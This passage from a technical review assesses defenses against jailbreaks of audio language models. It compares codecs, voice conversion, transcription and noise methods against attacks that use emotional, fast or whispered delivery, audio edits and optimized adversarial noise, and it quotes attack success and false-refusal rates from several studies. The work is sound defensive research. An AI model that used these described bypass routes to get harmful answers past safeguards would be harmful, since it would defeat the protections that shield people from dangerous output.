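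Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, adjust the strength of purification for each recording. Their system lightly purifies a copy and measures how much a deepfake detector's score changes. It purifies the recording strongly only if the change is large, which suggests optimized noise. The system purifies the spectrogram's loudness values and keeps the original phase, so it can reuse a diffusion model built for images. If a similar system screened the input to an audio language model, it might well let edited speech through unpurified, because an edit such as a scream doesn't depend on a fragile pattern that light purification would disturb.

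Light purification should leave delivery largely intact. Pitch movements and pauses last for tenths of a second and stand out from a small amount of noise, so the network is unlikely to change them much. Enough noise would erase them, but only after erasing the consonants.

### Neural codecs

A neural codec compresses audio with a trained network instead of hand-written rules. Défossez, Copet and colleagues at Meta introduced one, EnCodec, in *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (2022). Its encoder turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors, its quantizer replaces each vector with a few code numbers, and its decoder generates a new waveform from the codes. For re-synthesis, the normalizer runs all three and gives the audio model the decoder's output.

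The encoder shortens the signal in four stages, by factors of 2, 4, 5 and 8, or 320 in total. At 24,000 samples per second, that leaves

24,000 / 320 = 75 frames per second

Each code number selects one of the 1,024 entries in a codebook, a learned list of vectors, and takes log₂(1,024) = 10 bits to store. *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026) gives the general formula:

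bitrate = frames per second × number of codebooks × bits per code

With eight codebooks, EnCodec's bitrate is 75 × 8 × 10 = 6,000 bits per second. Uncompressed 16-bit audio at the same sample rate takes 24,000 × 16 = 384,000 bits per second, 64 times as much.

Each frame therefore has 80 bits. *SoundStream* (2021), the paper on an earlier codec with the same frame rate, points out that a single codebook using all 80 bits would need 2⁸⁰ entries, about a million billion billion. Residual quantization avoids this by using small codebooks in sequence. Suppose the value to store is 7.3 and the first codebook contains multiples of 4. The quantizer picks 8, which leaves an error of −0.7. A second codebook of whole numbers contributes −1, for a total of 7, and a third with finer steps corrects the remaining 0.3. EnCodec does the same with vectors, and its eight codebooks hold only 8,192 entries in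 total.

This rounding can remove optimized noise. If a perturbation is too small to change any of the chosen codes, the decoder produces the same output as it would have without the attack. Prescott and colleagues varied the number of codebooks and found that using too few damaged the speech and using too many preserved more of the attack. An intermediate number worked best against an attacker who ignored the codec, but that advantage mostly disappeared when the attacker accounted for it.

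Neural codecs also damage speech less than older codecs at very low bitrates. Prescott and colleagues measured this with PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality on which a perfect copy scores 4.64. At about 4.5 kbit/s, EnCodec scored 2.5 and Mimi, a newer neural codec, scored 3.3. Opus scored 1.4 at the same nominal bitrate, and MP3 scored 1.5 at 8 kbit/s, the lowest bitrate it allows.

High fidelity has both benefits and drawbacks for a normalizer. Défossez and colleagues trained EnCodec to reproduce both the waveform and the spectrogram of its input, with extra networks that penalize unnatural output. Under this training, making an angry recording sound calm would count as an error.

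In *AffectCodec*, Meng, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran emotional speech through several codecs and tested how well software could still recognize the emotion. *Codec-SUPERB* (2024), an earlier codec benchmark, also uses this test. The table gives results for CREMA-D, a set of recordings by 91 actors. The loss is the relative drop in the emotion recognizers' score.

| Codec | Bitrate | Loss of emotion recognition | Word error rate |
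|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 1.5 kbit/s | 40.1% | 31.9% |
| EnCodec | 3 kbit/s | 27.3% | 10.7% |
| EnCodec | 6 kbit/s | 14.4% | 3.5% |
| DAC | 1.5 kbit/s | 40.5% | 21.5% |
| DAC | 3 kbit/s | 17.5% | 4.6% |
| DAC | 6 kbit/s | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| X-Codec | 1.5 kbit/s | 26.7% | 5.1% |
| X-Codec | 3 kbit/s | 8.5% | 3.3% |

At 6 kbit/s, most of the emotion survives. At 1.5 kbit/s, EnCodec and DAC (a codec of similar design) lose about 40 percent of the emotion recognition score, but between a fifth and a third of the words also come out wrong. X-Codec comes closest to what a normalizer needs, because its designers added features that help it preserve words. At 1.5 kbit/s, about one word in twenty comes out wrong, but nearly three-quarters of the emotion score remains.

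Meng and colleagues attribute the losses to codec training, which rewards accurate spectral detail and only indirectly preserves the movement of pitch and energy, so some of the delivery disappears when bits run short. This doesn't make a low-bitrate codec a good normalizer, because a lower recognition score may mean that anger now sounds like disgust or that the recording is garbled, and neither brings it closer to the neutral version of the request. Codec research is also moving toward preserving emotion. Meng and colleagues reserve part of every code for it, and their codec loses only 12.7 percent of the score on the same recordings at 1.5 kbit/s.

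FACodec could suit a defender better because it stores words, prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech), voice quality and acoustic detail in separate codes. A normalizer could in principle keep the codes for the words and substitute neutral prosody. This would require the codes to be cleanly separated, and Meng and colleagues note that a prosody stream covers only part of what conveys emotion.

### Giving the words a new voice

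Voice conversion makes one person's speech sound like another's. A typical system extracts a sequence of speech units (short sound categories, roughly like fragments of phonemes), a pitch contour, and sometimes loudness from the recording. It then combines these with a description of the target voice to generate a new waveform, which destroys nearly all of the original's fine detail. Prescott and colleagues cite earlier work in which voice conversion disrupted inaudible watermarks but preserved the words.

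Ordinary voice conversion keeps the original rhythm and the shape of the pitch contour, because film dubbing and similar uses depend on them. An angry speaker therefore still sounds angry after conversion, but in a different voice. Attackers can also use voice conversion to make edited speech, as Cheng and colleagues did for their celebrity accents.

To remove delivery, a converter also has to discard the original pitch and timing. It can replace the pitch contour with a flat or newly generated one. Timing is slightly harder to remove because repeated units preserve it. If each unit covers 20 milliseconds, a 100-millisecond vowel appears as the same unit five times in a row. The software can delete the repeats and have another network assign typical durations.

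A converter that only flattened pitch would leave Qian and Li's fast-speech attack almost intact, because their fast readings had nearly normal pitch variance but ran at 235 words per minute, compared with 150 for the neutral ones. Their panicked readings differed in both pitch and speed, with 2.4 times the pitch variance of the neutral ones and a rate of 185 words per minute. Correcting loudness isn't enough either, because Qian and Li had already set every recording to −23 LUFS, and the panicked readings still drew harmful answers from Qwen2-Audio for 38 of 95 requests, compared with 4 for the neutral ones.

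Even flattened voice conversion can leave traces of the original voice. The units represent sounds as the speaker pronounced them, so an accent may survive in the vowels, and a screamed sentence may produce different units from the same sentence read calmly.

Transcribing the speech with a speech recognizer and reading the transcript aloud with a text-to-speech system removes much more. If the recognizer writes the same sentence for a scream, a whisper and a strong accent, the synthetic voice produces the same audio for all three. This comes closest to the goal of giving the model the same standard recording however the speech was edited. But a developer who has a transcript could go back to a cascaded system, so re-synthesis makes sense mainly when the model accepts only speech.

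### What each method keeps

The table's emotion entries for neural codecs are based on measurements by Meng and colleagues. The other entries are estimated from how each method works and are for moderate settings unless the table gives a bitrate. "Flattened" means the converter replaces both pitch and timing.

| Method | Words | Timing | Pitch contour | Emotion | Speaker identity | Fine waveform detail |
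|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral subtraction, Wiener filter | mostly | yes | yes | yes | yes | mostly |
| RNNoise, DeepFilterNet | mostly | yes | yes | mostly | yes | partly |
| Noise flooding | mostly | yes | yes | yes | mostly | under noise |
| MP3, AAC, Opus | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Rebuilding from a mel-spectrogram | mostly | yes | yes | mostly | mostly | little |
| Diffusion, few steps | mostly | yes | yes | mostly | mostly | little |
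| Neural codec, 6 kbit/s | mostly | yes | mostly | mostly | mostly | little |
| Neural codec, 1.5 kbit/s | partly | yes | partly | partly | partly | no |
| Ordinary voice conversion | mostly | yes | shape only | mostly | no | no |
| Flattened voice conversion | mostly | no | no | little | no | no |
| Transcript and text-to-speech | mostly | no | no | no | no | no |

Optimized noise depends on the feature in the table's last column, while edited speech depends mainly on timing, pitch and emotion. Most of the methods change the feature in the last column and leave the other three nearly unchanged, so a codec or a diffusion model should help against optimized noise but do little about a scream. Only the methods in the bottom two rows remove delivery, and they rely on software to identify every sound or word correctly.

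### When re-synthesis changes the words

Re-synthesis can turn an unclear sound into a clear but wrong one. If a passing car obscures the first consonant of "pin", the audio model receives a blurred sound that could be a "p" or a "b", and it can use the rest of the sentence to decide. A generative decoder has learned to produce clean speech, so it tends to output one consonant or the other. If it outputs "b", the audio model receives a clear "bin" with no sign of the error. Low-bitrate codecs, diffusion models with too many steps and voice converters can all introduce errors this way.

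Speech recognizers make larger substitutions because they also predict which words are likely. They tend to replace rare names with common ones, or with others that sound alike. For example, a recognizer that confuses Celexa, an antidepressant, with Celebrex, a painkiller, changes the meaning of a medical question before the synthetic voice reads it out. Some recognizers also add whole phrases during silence or noise.

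A missing word can change whether a request seems harmful. If someone asks how to make a bath bomb and the recognizer drops "bath", the model will probably refuse a harmless question. If a harmful request loses its key word, the model may answer a different, harmless question. Screams and very fast speech are harder to transcribe, so these errors will be most common in the recordings the defense is supposed to handle.

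An attacker can cause such errors deliberately. In an attack described by Hussain and colleagues, optimized noise made DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open speech recognizer, transcribe a phrase of the attacker's choice in every test. If a normalizer relied on such a recognizer, its synthetic voice would read that phrase aloud, and the model would receive clear speech containing words that a person could not make out in the original recording.

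## How many refusals come back when the speech was edited?

No published paper appears to report a direct test of how many refusals come back when edited speech is corrected. A simple test would be to edit a set of spoken harmful requests, correct their rate, pitch or voice, and count the harmful answers before and after the correction, with the unedited recordings going through the same correction as a control. Researchers have tried resampling, noise reduction and compression mostly against optimized noise, as in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) and *AudioJailbreak* (2025).

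Work on edited speech has concentrated on finding the edits that succeed. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Jailbreak*, built a toolkit that changes pitch, tempo and volume, adds fades, cuts out up to a tenth of a second, and mixes in rain, music or an inaudible tone above 20 kHz. A search program then looks for the combination and strength of edits that make the model's answer least like a refusal. A normalizer could reverse some of these edits, but it can't restore audio that was cut out. No defense is needed against the tone if the model takes 16 kHz audio, because a proper conversion to that rate removes it.

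Estimates of how well normalization would work therefore have to be indirect. If a study measures how many harmful answers an edit adds, that number is the most a normalizer could remove by undoing the edit.

### The same words in six deliveries

The most useful measurements come from PJ-Break, a study Qian and Li published in July 2026. They took 100 harmful requests from two public test sets and had Microsoft's speech synthesizer read each one in six ways. Five deliveries used the same voice, and the sixth, a commanding one, used a different, male voice because the first couldn't go low enough. They removed five requests, three of them because a transcript of the audio differed too much from the text, which left 95.

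An answer counted as harmful if it contained more than 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), not counting refusal phrases, and at least two of three automatic judges classified it as harmful. The table shows the results for Qwen2-Audio. The third column shows each count minus the neutral count, and the last shows the stretch factor that would bring each delivery to the neutral pace of 150 words per minute.

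| Delivery | Harmful answers | Excess over neutral | Pitch variance | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 of 95 | – | 1.0× | 1.00 |
| Panic | 38 of 95 | 34 | 2.4× | 1.23 |
| Anger | 35 of 95 | 31 | 1.8× | 1.17 |
| Fast | 32 of 95 | 28 | 1.1× | 1.57 |
| Commanding | 29 of 95 | 25 | 0.9× | 0.93 |
| Whisper | 28 of 95 | 24 | 0.4× | 0.80 |

These counts come from recordings already set to −23 LUFS and resampled to 16 kHz, so those two steps alone don't restore the refusals. They may still have prevented some harmful answers, but Qian and Li didn't test the audio without them.

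Now suppose a normalizer turned every panicked recording into exactly the neutral one. Qwen2-Audio would then respond as it did to the neutral recordings, and the number of harmful answers would fall from 38 to 4:

largest net recovery = 38/95 − 4/95 = 34/95, or about 36 percentage points

The remaining four requests succeed in a neutral voice, so correcting the delivery can't stop them. That count is uncertain because there were only 95 requests, and Qian and Li's 95 percent confidence interval for the neutral-voice success rate is 1.6 to 10.3 percent. Thirty-four fewer harmful answers wouldn't necessarily mean 34 more refusals, because an attack also fails when the model gives a short or irrelevant answer.

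A real normalizer would recover less than this, and judging by the table, partial corrections may recover very little. Commanding and whispered speech are slower and vary less in pitch than neutral speech, yet they produced about seven times as many harmful answers. If a normalizer flattens the pitch of a panicked voice but leaves it fast, the result may resemble another delivery that also jailbreaks the model. Whispering also gives a pitch shifter no real pitch to correct, because the vocal folds don't vibrate.

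An attacker who tries all six deliveries gets a harmful answer to 44 of the 95 requests. This is only six more than with panic alone, so the deliveries mostly succeed on the same requests. A perfect normalizer would turn the six attempts into the same recording, and a model that always gives the same answer to the same input would answer only the original four. If the normalizer were imperfect, the six recordings would still differ slightly, and the attacker would have six chances.

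### Do the results hold elsewhere?

Normalization could restore fewer refusals on a stronger model. GPT-4o answered 2 of the 95 requests (2.1 percent) in the neutral voice and 15 in at least one delivery, so perfect normalization would restore about 13 refusals. Qian and Li also report success rates across the six deliveries of 21.2 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 39.8 percent for SALMONN. These are well above the rates for text and neutral speech, but Qian and Li treat them as descriptive.

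Human speech seems to have a similar effect. Three people, coached to sound panicked, each recorded 20 requests, and 25 of the 60 recordings drew harmful answers. The paper gives no results for neutral readings by the same people, so it is unknown how many refusals editing human speech could bring back.

Qian and Li's results for fast speech conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues. When Cheng and colleagues sped recordings up by a factor of 1.5, the success rate of attacks on Qwen2-Audio rose by only 1.1 percentage points. Qian and Li's fast readings were 1.57 times the neutral pace, and the rate on the same model rose by 29 points. The studies used different requests, synthesizers and judges. Cheng and colleagues also changed the tempo of a finished recording, while Qian and Li had the synthesizer speak faster. None of these differences obviously explains such a large gap.

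Correcting speed on Qwen2-Audio could prevent up to 28 of the 32 harmful answers to fast speech if Qian and Li's result is typical, but it is hardly worth the effort if Cheng and colleagues' result is. Qian and Li withheld their recordings and code to avoid helping attackers, which makes it harder for others to find out which result is typical.

### When the wording changes too

Emotional people often change their words as well as their tone. Qian and Li added urgent, angry or authoritative phrases to the requests and had the synthesizer read them in a flat voice. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 11 of the 95 requests, and to 48 when the delivery was emotional too. A perfect acoustic normalizer would keep the added phrases, so it could reduce 48 to about 11, but not to 4.

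In *StyleBreak*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give wording a larger role. They had GPT-4 rewrite each request in emotional language, then synthesized it as speech with a randomly chosen combination of emotion, age and gender. The table shows attack success rates when the attacker had three tries per request. The last column shows how much of that success a normalizer could remove by undoing the changes to the voice.

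| Model | Original request | Emotional wording | Wording and voice | Added by the voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.0% | 15.3% | 17.2% | 1.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.0% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 2.6 points |
| Ultravox | 4.0% | 5.4% | 14.8% | 9.4 points |
| MERaLiON | 4.0% | 20.5% | 35.1% | 14.6 points |

When a trained program chose the style for each request, the attack's success rate on Qwen2-Audio rose to 30.5 percent. The program's choice of emotion affects both the wording and the voice, so this result doesn't show how much each contributed to the increase. The figures for random styles still suggest that a normalizer would do little to protect the two Qwen models from this attack and rather more to protect the other two.

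Li and colleagues' results also matter for choosing a standard voice. With the original wording, jailbreaks in elderly voices succeeded most often and those in children's voices least often, with an average difference of 13.3 percent (presumably percentage points). Male voices succeeded more often than female ones, by 8.3 percent. All four models showed this pattern. A re-synthesis system that gave everyone an elderly man's voice could therefore increase the number of harmful answers, while a higher-pitched voice might reduce it. Li and colleagues suggest that the models are more robust to higher-pitched speech, but they didn't test whether the models understood children's voices less well.

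Changing the voice also changes how often a model refuses harmless requests. *AOR-Bench* (2026) measures this with questions that sound dangerous but aren't. Qwen3-Omni, Alibaba's later open model, refused 49.8 percent of them in a neutral voice, 45.5 percent in a fearful one and 44.5 percent in a happy one. Making a frightened speaker sound neutral would therefore raise false refusals by about four percentage points. Gemini 2.5 refused 67.3 percent in a fearful voice and 65.8 percent in a neutral one, so the same change would lower its false refusals by about 1.5 points.

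Speed has opposite effects on different models too. Faster speech led to more false refusals from Gemini 2.5 and fewer from Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Omni. A designer would have to choose the target pace and voice separately for each model and recheck them after every update.

### Adding noise to emotional speech

Qian and Li tested two defenses that add noise to the audio but don't correct the delivery: noise flooding at 20 decibels and an adapted version of the SmoothGuard system. In a small pilot on Qwen2-Audio, they compared these with three other defenses. They measured false refusals on 500 harmless emotional recordings.

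| Defense | How it works | Attack success rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.3% | not given |
| Noise flooding | adds noise to the input | 14.7% | 8.4% |
| Immune, adapted to audio | steers the model toward safe answers as it writes | 12.6% | 4.6% |
| SmoothGuard, adapted to audio | adds noise to the input and groups the resulting answers | 9.5% | 4.0% |
| Pro-Guard-Lite | checks the words, the delivery and the answer | 6.3% | 2.8% |
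| Pro-Guard-Full | also uses the model's internal scores | 3.2% | 2.0% |

Noise flooding appears to have removed about two-thirds of the harmful answers, which is more than one would expect from noise too faint to hide a panicked voice. Part of the drop may come from how Qian and Li counted. The undefended rate of 46.3 percent counts an attack as successful if any of six tries at a request worked. The defended rates come from separate test runs, reported only as percentages, and the paper doesn't make clear whether they were counted the same way.

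If each recording was counted separately, the fair baseline would be much lower. The six deliveries produced 166 harmful answers from 570 recordings, or 29.1 percent. Noise flooding would then have cut the rate by about half, to 14.7 percent.

The noise may also have made Qwen2-Audio less likely to answer anything in full. Cheng and colleagues found that crowd noise lowered this model's attack success rate by 7.7 points on requests read in an ordinary voice, where there was no unusual delivery to undo. Qian and Li didn't report results for neutral recordings with noise added, which they would have needed to tell the two explanations apart. They also didn't give the false refusal rate without a defense, so it isn't clear how much of the 8.4 percent the noise caused.

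Pro-Guard, Qian and Li's own system, has the best figures in the table, but they tuned it to a single setting. Pro-Guard-Lite also uses Llama Guard 3, one of the three judges used to decide whether an attack succeeded. Because it blocks what Llama Guard 3 flags, it will tend to do well when scored by the same model. Qian and Li acknowledge these problems and describe the comparison as a pilot.

When parts of Pro-Guard were removed one at a time, attack success rates rose most without the check on the words and next most without the check for unusual delivery. Pro-Guard uses panic in the voice as a warning sign, whereas a normalizer would erase it.

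### Transcribing the speech first

A transcript removes delivery more thoroughly than any filter, and Qian and Li's data give a rough estimate of the effect. Qwen2-Audio gave four harmful answers when it received the 95 requests as text, the same number as for neutral speech. Qian and Li had also excluded requests whose transcripts had a word error rate of 5 percent or more, so a speech recognizer could evidently transcribe nearly all the remaining recordings correctly. Transcribing the panicked requests should therefore reduce the harmful answers from 38 to about four, close to the largest possible recovery.

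This estimate assumes the model receives the transcript as text. If a synthetic voice read it aloud, the result would depend on how the model responds to that voice.

The closest published test gave mixed results. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) compared their own defense with using Whisper to process the audio before Qwen2-Audio answered. They don't explain whether the model received only the transcript or the audio as well. Their three test sets contain several kinds of attack, and the table gives the share of unsafe answers for each.

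| Defense | AJailBench | JALMBench selection | SACRED-Bench dialogues | Change in false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.55% | 16.70% | 42.45% | – |
| Whisper transcription | 12.15% | 31.09% | 3.17% | +1.4 points |
| ALMGuard | 13.09% | 22.73% | 43.55% | +12.0 points |
| Defensive prompt | 9.73% | 26.96% | 33.94% | +12.0 points |
| AEGIS | 0.80% | 0.80% | 0.00% | +5.3 points |

Transcription barely changed the first result, as one would expect, because the attack lies in the words and a transcript preserves them. Liao and colleagues used the original part of Song and colleagues' AJailBench benchmark, in which a synthesizer reads written jailbreaks aloud. Song and colleagues also made a version with changes to pitch, speed and background sound, and testing transcription on that version would have been much more informative.

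Transcription cut the share of unsafe answers on the multi-speaker dialogues in SACRED-Bench from 42 to 3 percent. That drop is far larger than undoing a change of voice could explain. These attacks spread a harmful request across a conversation, and the transcript may have made the request easier to recognize.

Unsafe answers nearly doubled on the selection from JALMBench, the benchmark by Peng and colleagues. The selection includes requests that spell out a harmful word letter by letter. Whisper may have joined the letters into words, allowing Qwen2-Audio to understand and answer the requests. This is only a guess, because Liao and colleagues don't break the result down by attack. But any normalizer that makes unclear speech clearer could also help a model carry out a harmful request it would otherwise have misunderstood.

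ALMGuard, another defense in the comparison, also alters the input. It adds a fixed pattern to selected bands of the mel-spectrogram to trigger the model's safety behavior. It did not improve results on any of the three sets, and it raised the false refusal rate by 12 percentage points.

### Twenty edits per request

A patient attacker will try more than one edit. Feng and colleagues tested ten open models with 20 versions of each of 100 harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful if any of the 20 versions worked. They ran this test in two ways.

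The first kind of repeated sampling changed the English recording with ordinary audio software. Tempo ranged from 0.80 to 1.25 times the original, pitch shifted by up to about three semitones either way, and volume changed by −12 to +6 decibels. The software could also add noise, echo, filtering, compression or silence. These edits were mild, and Whisper's word error rate averaged 1.9 percent on a sample of the recordings.

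The second kind generated new speech and varied the emotion, accent, age, gender, pace and language. Feng and colleagues translated the requests into nine other languages, and 1,717 of the 2,000 recordings weren't in English. An acoustic normalizer can change the voice in a Korean recording but not the language.

The next table gives averages over the ten models. The last row is calculated rather than tested, and assumes a normalizer that restores the original recording after any of the 20 audio edits and leaves harmless requests unchanged.

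| Defense | Unedited requests | 20 audio edits | 20 deliveries and languages | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 22.3% | 45.8% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield, a safety check | 4.4% | 18.9% | 44.1% | 30.7% |
| Defensive prompt | 0.3% | 2.2% | 9.8% | 46.1% |
| Perfect normalizer (calculated) | 7.1% | 7.1% | unknown | 17.1% |

Normalizing the audio edits could turn at most 22.3 − 7.1 = 15.2 percentage points, or about two-thirds of the successful attacks, back into refusals. This calculation is fairly reliable because the 20 versions always included the unedited recording and the models were set to give the same answer to the same input. A real normalizer would recover fewer refusals, especially on echo and filtering, which the usual corrections for speed, pitch and loudness don't address.

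Individual models differ widely from the average. On Audio Flamingo 3, an open model from Nvidia, the 20 edits raised the number of successful requests from 22 to 62 out of 100, so a perfect normalizer could prevent 40. It could prevent 27 on MOSS-Audio-8B and 21 on Voxtral-Small. The edits added only one success on Qwen3-Omni and two on DeSTA2.5-Audio, so a developer using either of those models would gain almost nothing from normalizing this kind of edit.

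No such limit can be calculated for the second attack, because part of the rise from 7.1 to 45.8 percent comes from translation, and Feng and colleagues don't report how often the English versions succeeded on their own. A system could transcribe the speech and translate it into English, but that would change the words as well as the sound.

### Defenses that leave the audio alone

VoiceShield, a classifier built on Whisper, screens the recording before the model receives it. It cut the success rate of obvious written jailbreaks read aloud from 17.6 to 0.4 percent. Against the 20 deliveries and languages, it lowered the rate only from 45.8 to 44.1 percent, while false refusals rose from 17.1 to 30.7 percent. A safety check that takes audio can evidently be as sensitive to delivery and language as the model it protects.

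The defensive prompt did much better. It's a short written instruction to answer harmless requests normally and to refuse practical help with harmful ones. It cut the average success rate of the audio edits to 2.2 percent. That is lower than a perfect normalizer could achieve, because the prompt also stops the model from answering unedited harmful requests, which a normalizer would pass along unchanged.

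But false refusals rose sharply, from 6 to 53 percent for Audio Flamingo 3 and from 14 to 26 percent for Fun-Audio-Chat. At 53 percent, Audio Flamingo 3 would be nearly useless for sensitive but legitimate questions. If a normalizer really did leave false refusals at 17.1 percent, many developers would accept its higher attack success rate.

Prompts are also less dependable than these averages suggest. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, a different defensive prompt raised Qwen2-Audio's share of unsafe answers on the JALMBench selection from 16.7 to 27.0 percent. *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a prompt with three examples of dangerous questions and safe answers, translated into the speaker's language. The prompt lowered Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate by 19.9 percentage points in Italian but only 5.5 in German, and it didn't consistently help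 MiniCPM.

AEGIS changes the model's internal processing instead. Liao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of six models. The classifiers could separate successful harmful requests from harmless ones, even though the models showed almost no tendency to refuse. Liao and colleagues conclude that the models detect the risk but that detecting it doesn't lead to a refusal. AEGIS reads a risk score from a middle layer and, when the score is high, switches on small trained additions in later layers that push the model toward refusing.

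If that explanation is right, cleaning up the audio treats the problem in the wrong place, because the information needed for a refusal has already reached the model. But the harmful and harmless recordings may also have differed in style, and a classifier could have used those differences without detecting harm. AEGIS still did far better in the table than transcription or prompting, with at most 0.8 percent unsafe answers on every set, including those Liao and colleagues left out of training. They compared the defenses only on Qwen2-Audio. AEGIS also needs access to the model's internals, so developers using a closed model through an online service can't use it, though they can still process the audio before sending it.

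## How many refusals come back when the audio carries optimized noise?

Normalizers have much stronger published results against optimized noise than against edited speech. In the main tests, an attacker computes noise that makes an undefended model comply, and the researchers then process the finished recording before the model receives it. The attacker doesn't know about the processing, which favors the defender. Some of the same papers report much weaker protection when the attacker plans for the defense.

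### Flooding the attack with random noise

In *SpeechGuard* (2024), Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues at Amazon adapted noise flooding from earlier work on audio attacks to audio language models. They built four models by connecting a speech encoder to one of two open language models, Flan-T5 and Mistral 7B, and trained them to refuse harmful requests. Fifteen people read 180 harmful questions aloud. For recordings that a model had handled safely, they computed noise that pushed the model toward agreeing to help. They counted an attack as successful only if Anthropic's Claude 2.1 judged the answer unsafe and relevant to the question.

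They then added random noise to the attacked recordings at four strengths. The table shows the attack success rate for each. Strength is given as how many decibels louder the speech is than the added noise.

| Model | No defense | 60 dB | 48 dB | 30 dB | 24 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, no speech-recognition training | 90.3% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Flan-T5 | 90.9% | 8.1% | 4.4% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
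| Mistral | 93.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Mistral, extra safety training | 93.9% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Random noise added at 60 decibels below the speech has a millionth of the speech's power, yet it stopped more than nine in ten of the attacks that had succeeded without it. The attackers' noise averaged 62 to 68 decibels below the speech, so the random noise was only about 1.6 to 6 times as powerful as the pattern it disrupted.

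The way Peri and colleagues made the attacks probably explains part of this success. They stopped adjusting the noise as soon as the model gave a harmful answer, so many of the recordings may have barely worked, and a small disturbance could be enough to bring the refusal back. An attacker who kept optimizing past that point would presumably produce noise that is harder to disrupt.

Random noise can also cause harmful answers. Peri and colleagues added it to 158 recordings that carried no attack and that SpeechGPT, an open model from 2023, had handled safely. With three tries per recording, 20.3 percent drew a harmful answer at 30 decibels and 22.2 percent at 60 decibels. The rate was slightly higher at 60 decibels even though the noise was fainter, which suggests that SpeechGPT's answers to these questions were already unstable. On the four Amazon models, the same test gave rates between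 0.3 and 7.3 percent. A developer who wants to use noise flooding should therefore test it on ordinary harmful requests too.

### Removing the noise

*SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) tested the opposite approach, using a standard noise-reduction program. The researchers synthesized 246 harmful requests in three voices. Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, another open model, complied with none of them, either in clean speech or with random noise added. Optimized noise raised the attack success rate to an average of 79.5 percent on Qwen2-Audio and 91.7 percent on LLaMA-Omni.

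Their main interest was a defense inside the model called activation patching. It relies on comparing the model's internal activity for two versions of a request, x without the attacker's noise and x + δ with it. The researchers measured how much the output A of each internal unit, or neuron, changed between the two versions, averaged over the recording. They then selected the most affected neurons, typically 5 to 20 percent, and replaced their outputs:

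A(x + δ) ← A(x)

The rest of the model continues as usual, but with part of its internal activity restored to what it would have been without the attack.

The next table shows attack success rates on Qwen2-Audio, calculated from the share of attacks that Djanibekov and colleagues counted as stopped.

| Defense | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 79.5% |
| Noise reduction | 0.8% |
| Added white noise, three strengths | 1.4–4.1% |
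| Patching in the audio encoder | 0.1–0.7% |
| Patching in the language model | 1.0–3.7% |

Noise reduction restored more refusals than patching in the language model, the version Djanibekov and colleagues recommend, and almost as many as patching in the encoder. They argue for patching because of how well the model handles harmless speech afterwards.

The patching results are also optimistic, because Djanibekov and colleagues ran their safety tests with replacement values from the original recordings, made before the attack. A real defender would have only the attacked recording and would need to use a denoised copy of it, which the researchers did only in their tests on harmless speech. The table therefore doesn't show how many refusals a usable version of patching would restore, whereas the figure for noise reduction comes from a defense that anyone could install.

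All of these figures are less certain because a program scored the answers by searching for phrases such as "I can help" or "I'm sorry", so it could count a garbled answer as safe. One of the other defenses, which added a constant to a small share of the encoder's neurons, scored 100 percent. But it also made Qwen2-Audio get 86 percent of the words wrong when transcribing clear speech, so it had mostly stopped the model from understanding speech.

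The same scoring can exaggerate how well the attacks work. In one example of a successful jailbreak, Qwen2-Audio answered a request for a book promoting illegal drugs with a summary of *The Great Gatsby*.

In some recordings, the optimized noise also obscured the word that made the request harmful. Whisper transcribed "bomb" as "van" in one case, and its word error rate for bomb-related requests was 15 percent, compared with 0.6 percent under moderate random noise. If Qwen2-Audio made the same mistake, the request it processed contained nothing to refuse. Noise reduction might then restore the refusal by making the word clear again. Djanibekov and colleagues don't separate these cases from attacks in which the model recognized the harmful word and complied.

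### Six attacks on four models

The two studies used very similar attacks, so their results may not carry over to other attacks. *ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of them on Qwen2-Audio, LLaMA-Omni, Lyra-Base and Qwen2.5-Omni. Most of its tests used 520 harmful requests read by OpenAI's text-to-speech software.

Three of the six attacks rely on optimized noise. AdvWave adds a burst of noise after the request, AdvWave-P spreads noise over the whole recording, and an attack by Gupta and colleagues plays the same clip before every request. The other three change the words or their context. PAIR-Audio has a language model reword the request until the target complies, PAP-Audio uses persuasive arguments, and ICA places written examples of harmful answers before the spoken request.

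Jin and colleagues tried three simple ways of processing the audio, all at mild settings:

- **Gaussian noise:** They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 percent of full scale. For speech with an average (root-mean-square) amplitude of 10 percent of full scale, that puts the noise 20 decibels below the speech.
- **Local smoothing:** They replaced each sample with an average over a very short window. If the window covers two neighboring samples, the filter multiplies a frequency f by cos(πf/16,000), which is 0.98 at 1 kHz, 0.71 at 4 kHz and 0.20 at 7 kHz.
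- **Downsampling:** They converted the recording from 16 to 14 kHz and back, which removes the frequencies between 7 and 8 kHz and leaves nearly everything else.

They compared these with ALMGuard, their own defense, which adds its protective pattern to the recording instead of cleaning it.

The table gives the average attack success rate over all six attacks.

| Model | No defense | Gaussian noise | Smoothing | Downsampling | ALMGuard |
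|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 52.5% | 21.1% | 29.0% | 24.1% | 16.1% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 48.2% | 38.2% | 39.2% | 39.0% | 8.1% |
| Lyra-Base | 29.0% | 14.3% | 21.4% | 24.2% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36.9% | 27.9% | 24.0% | 26.1% | 20.7% |
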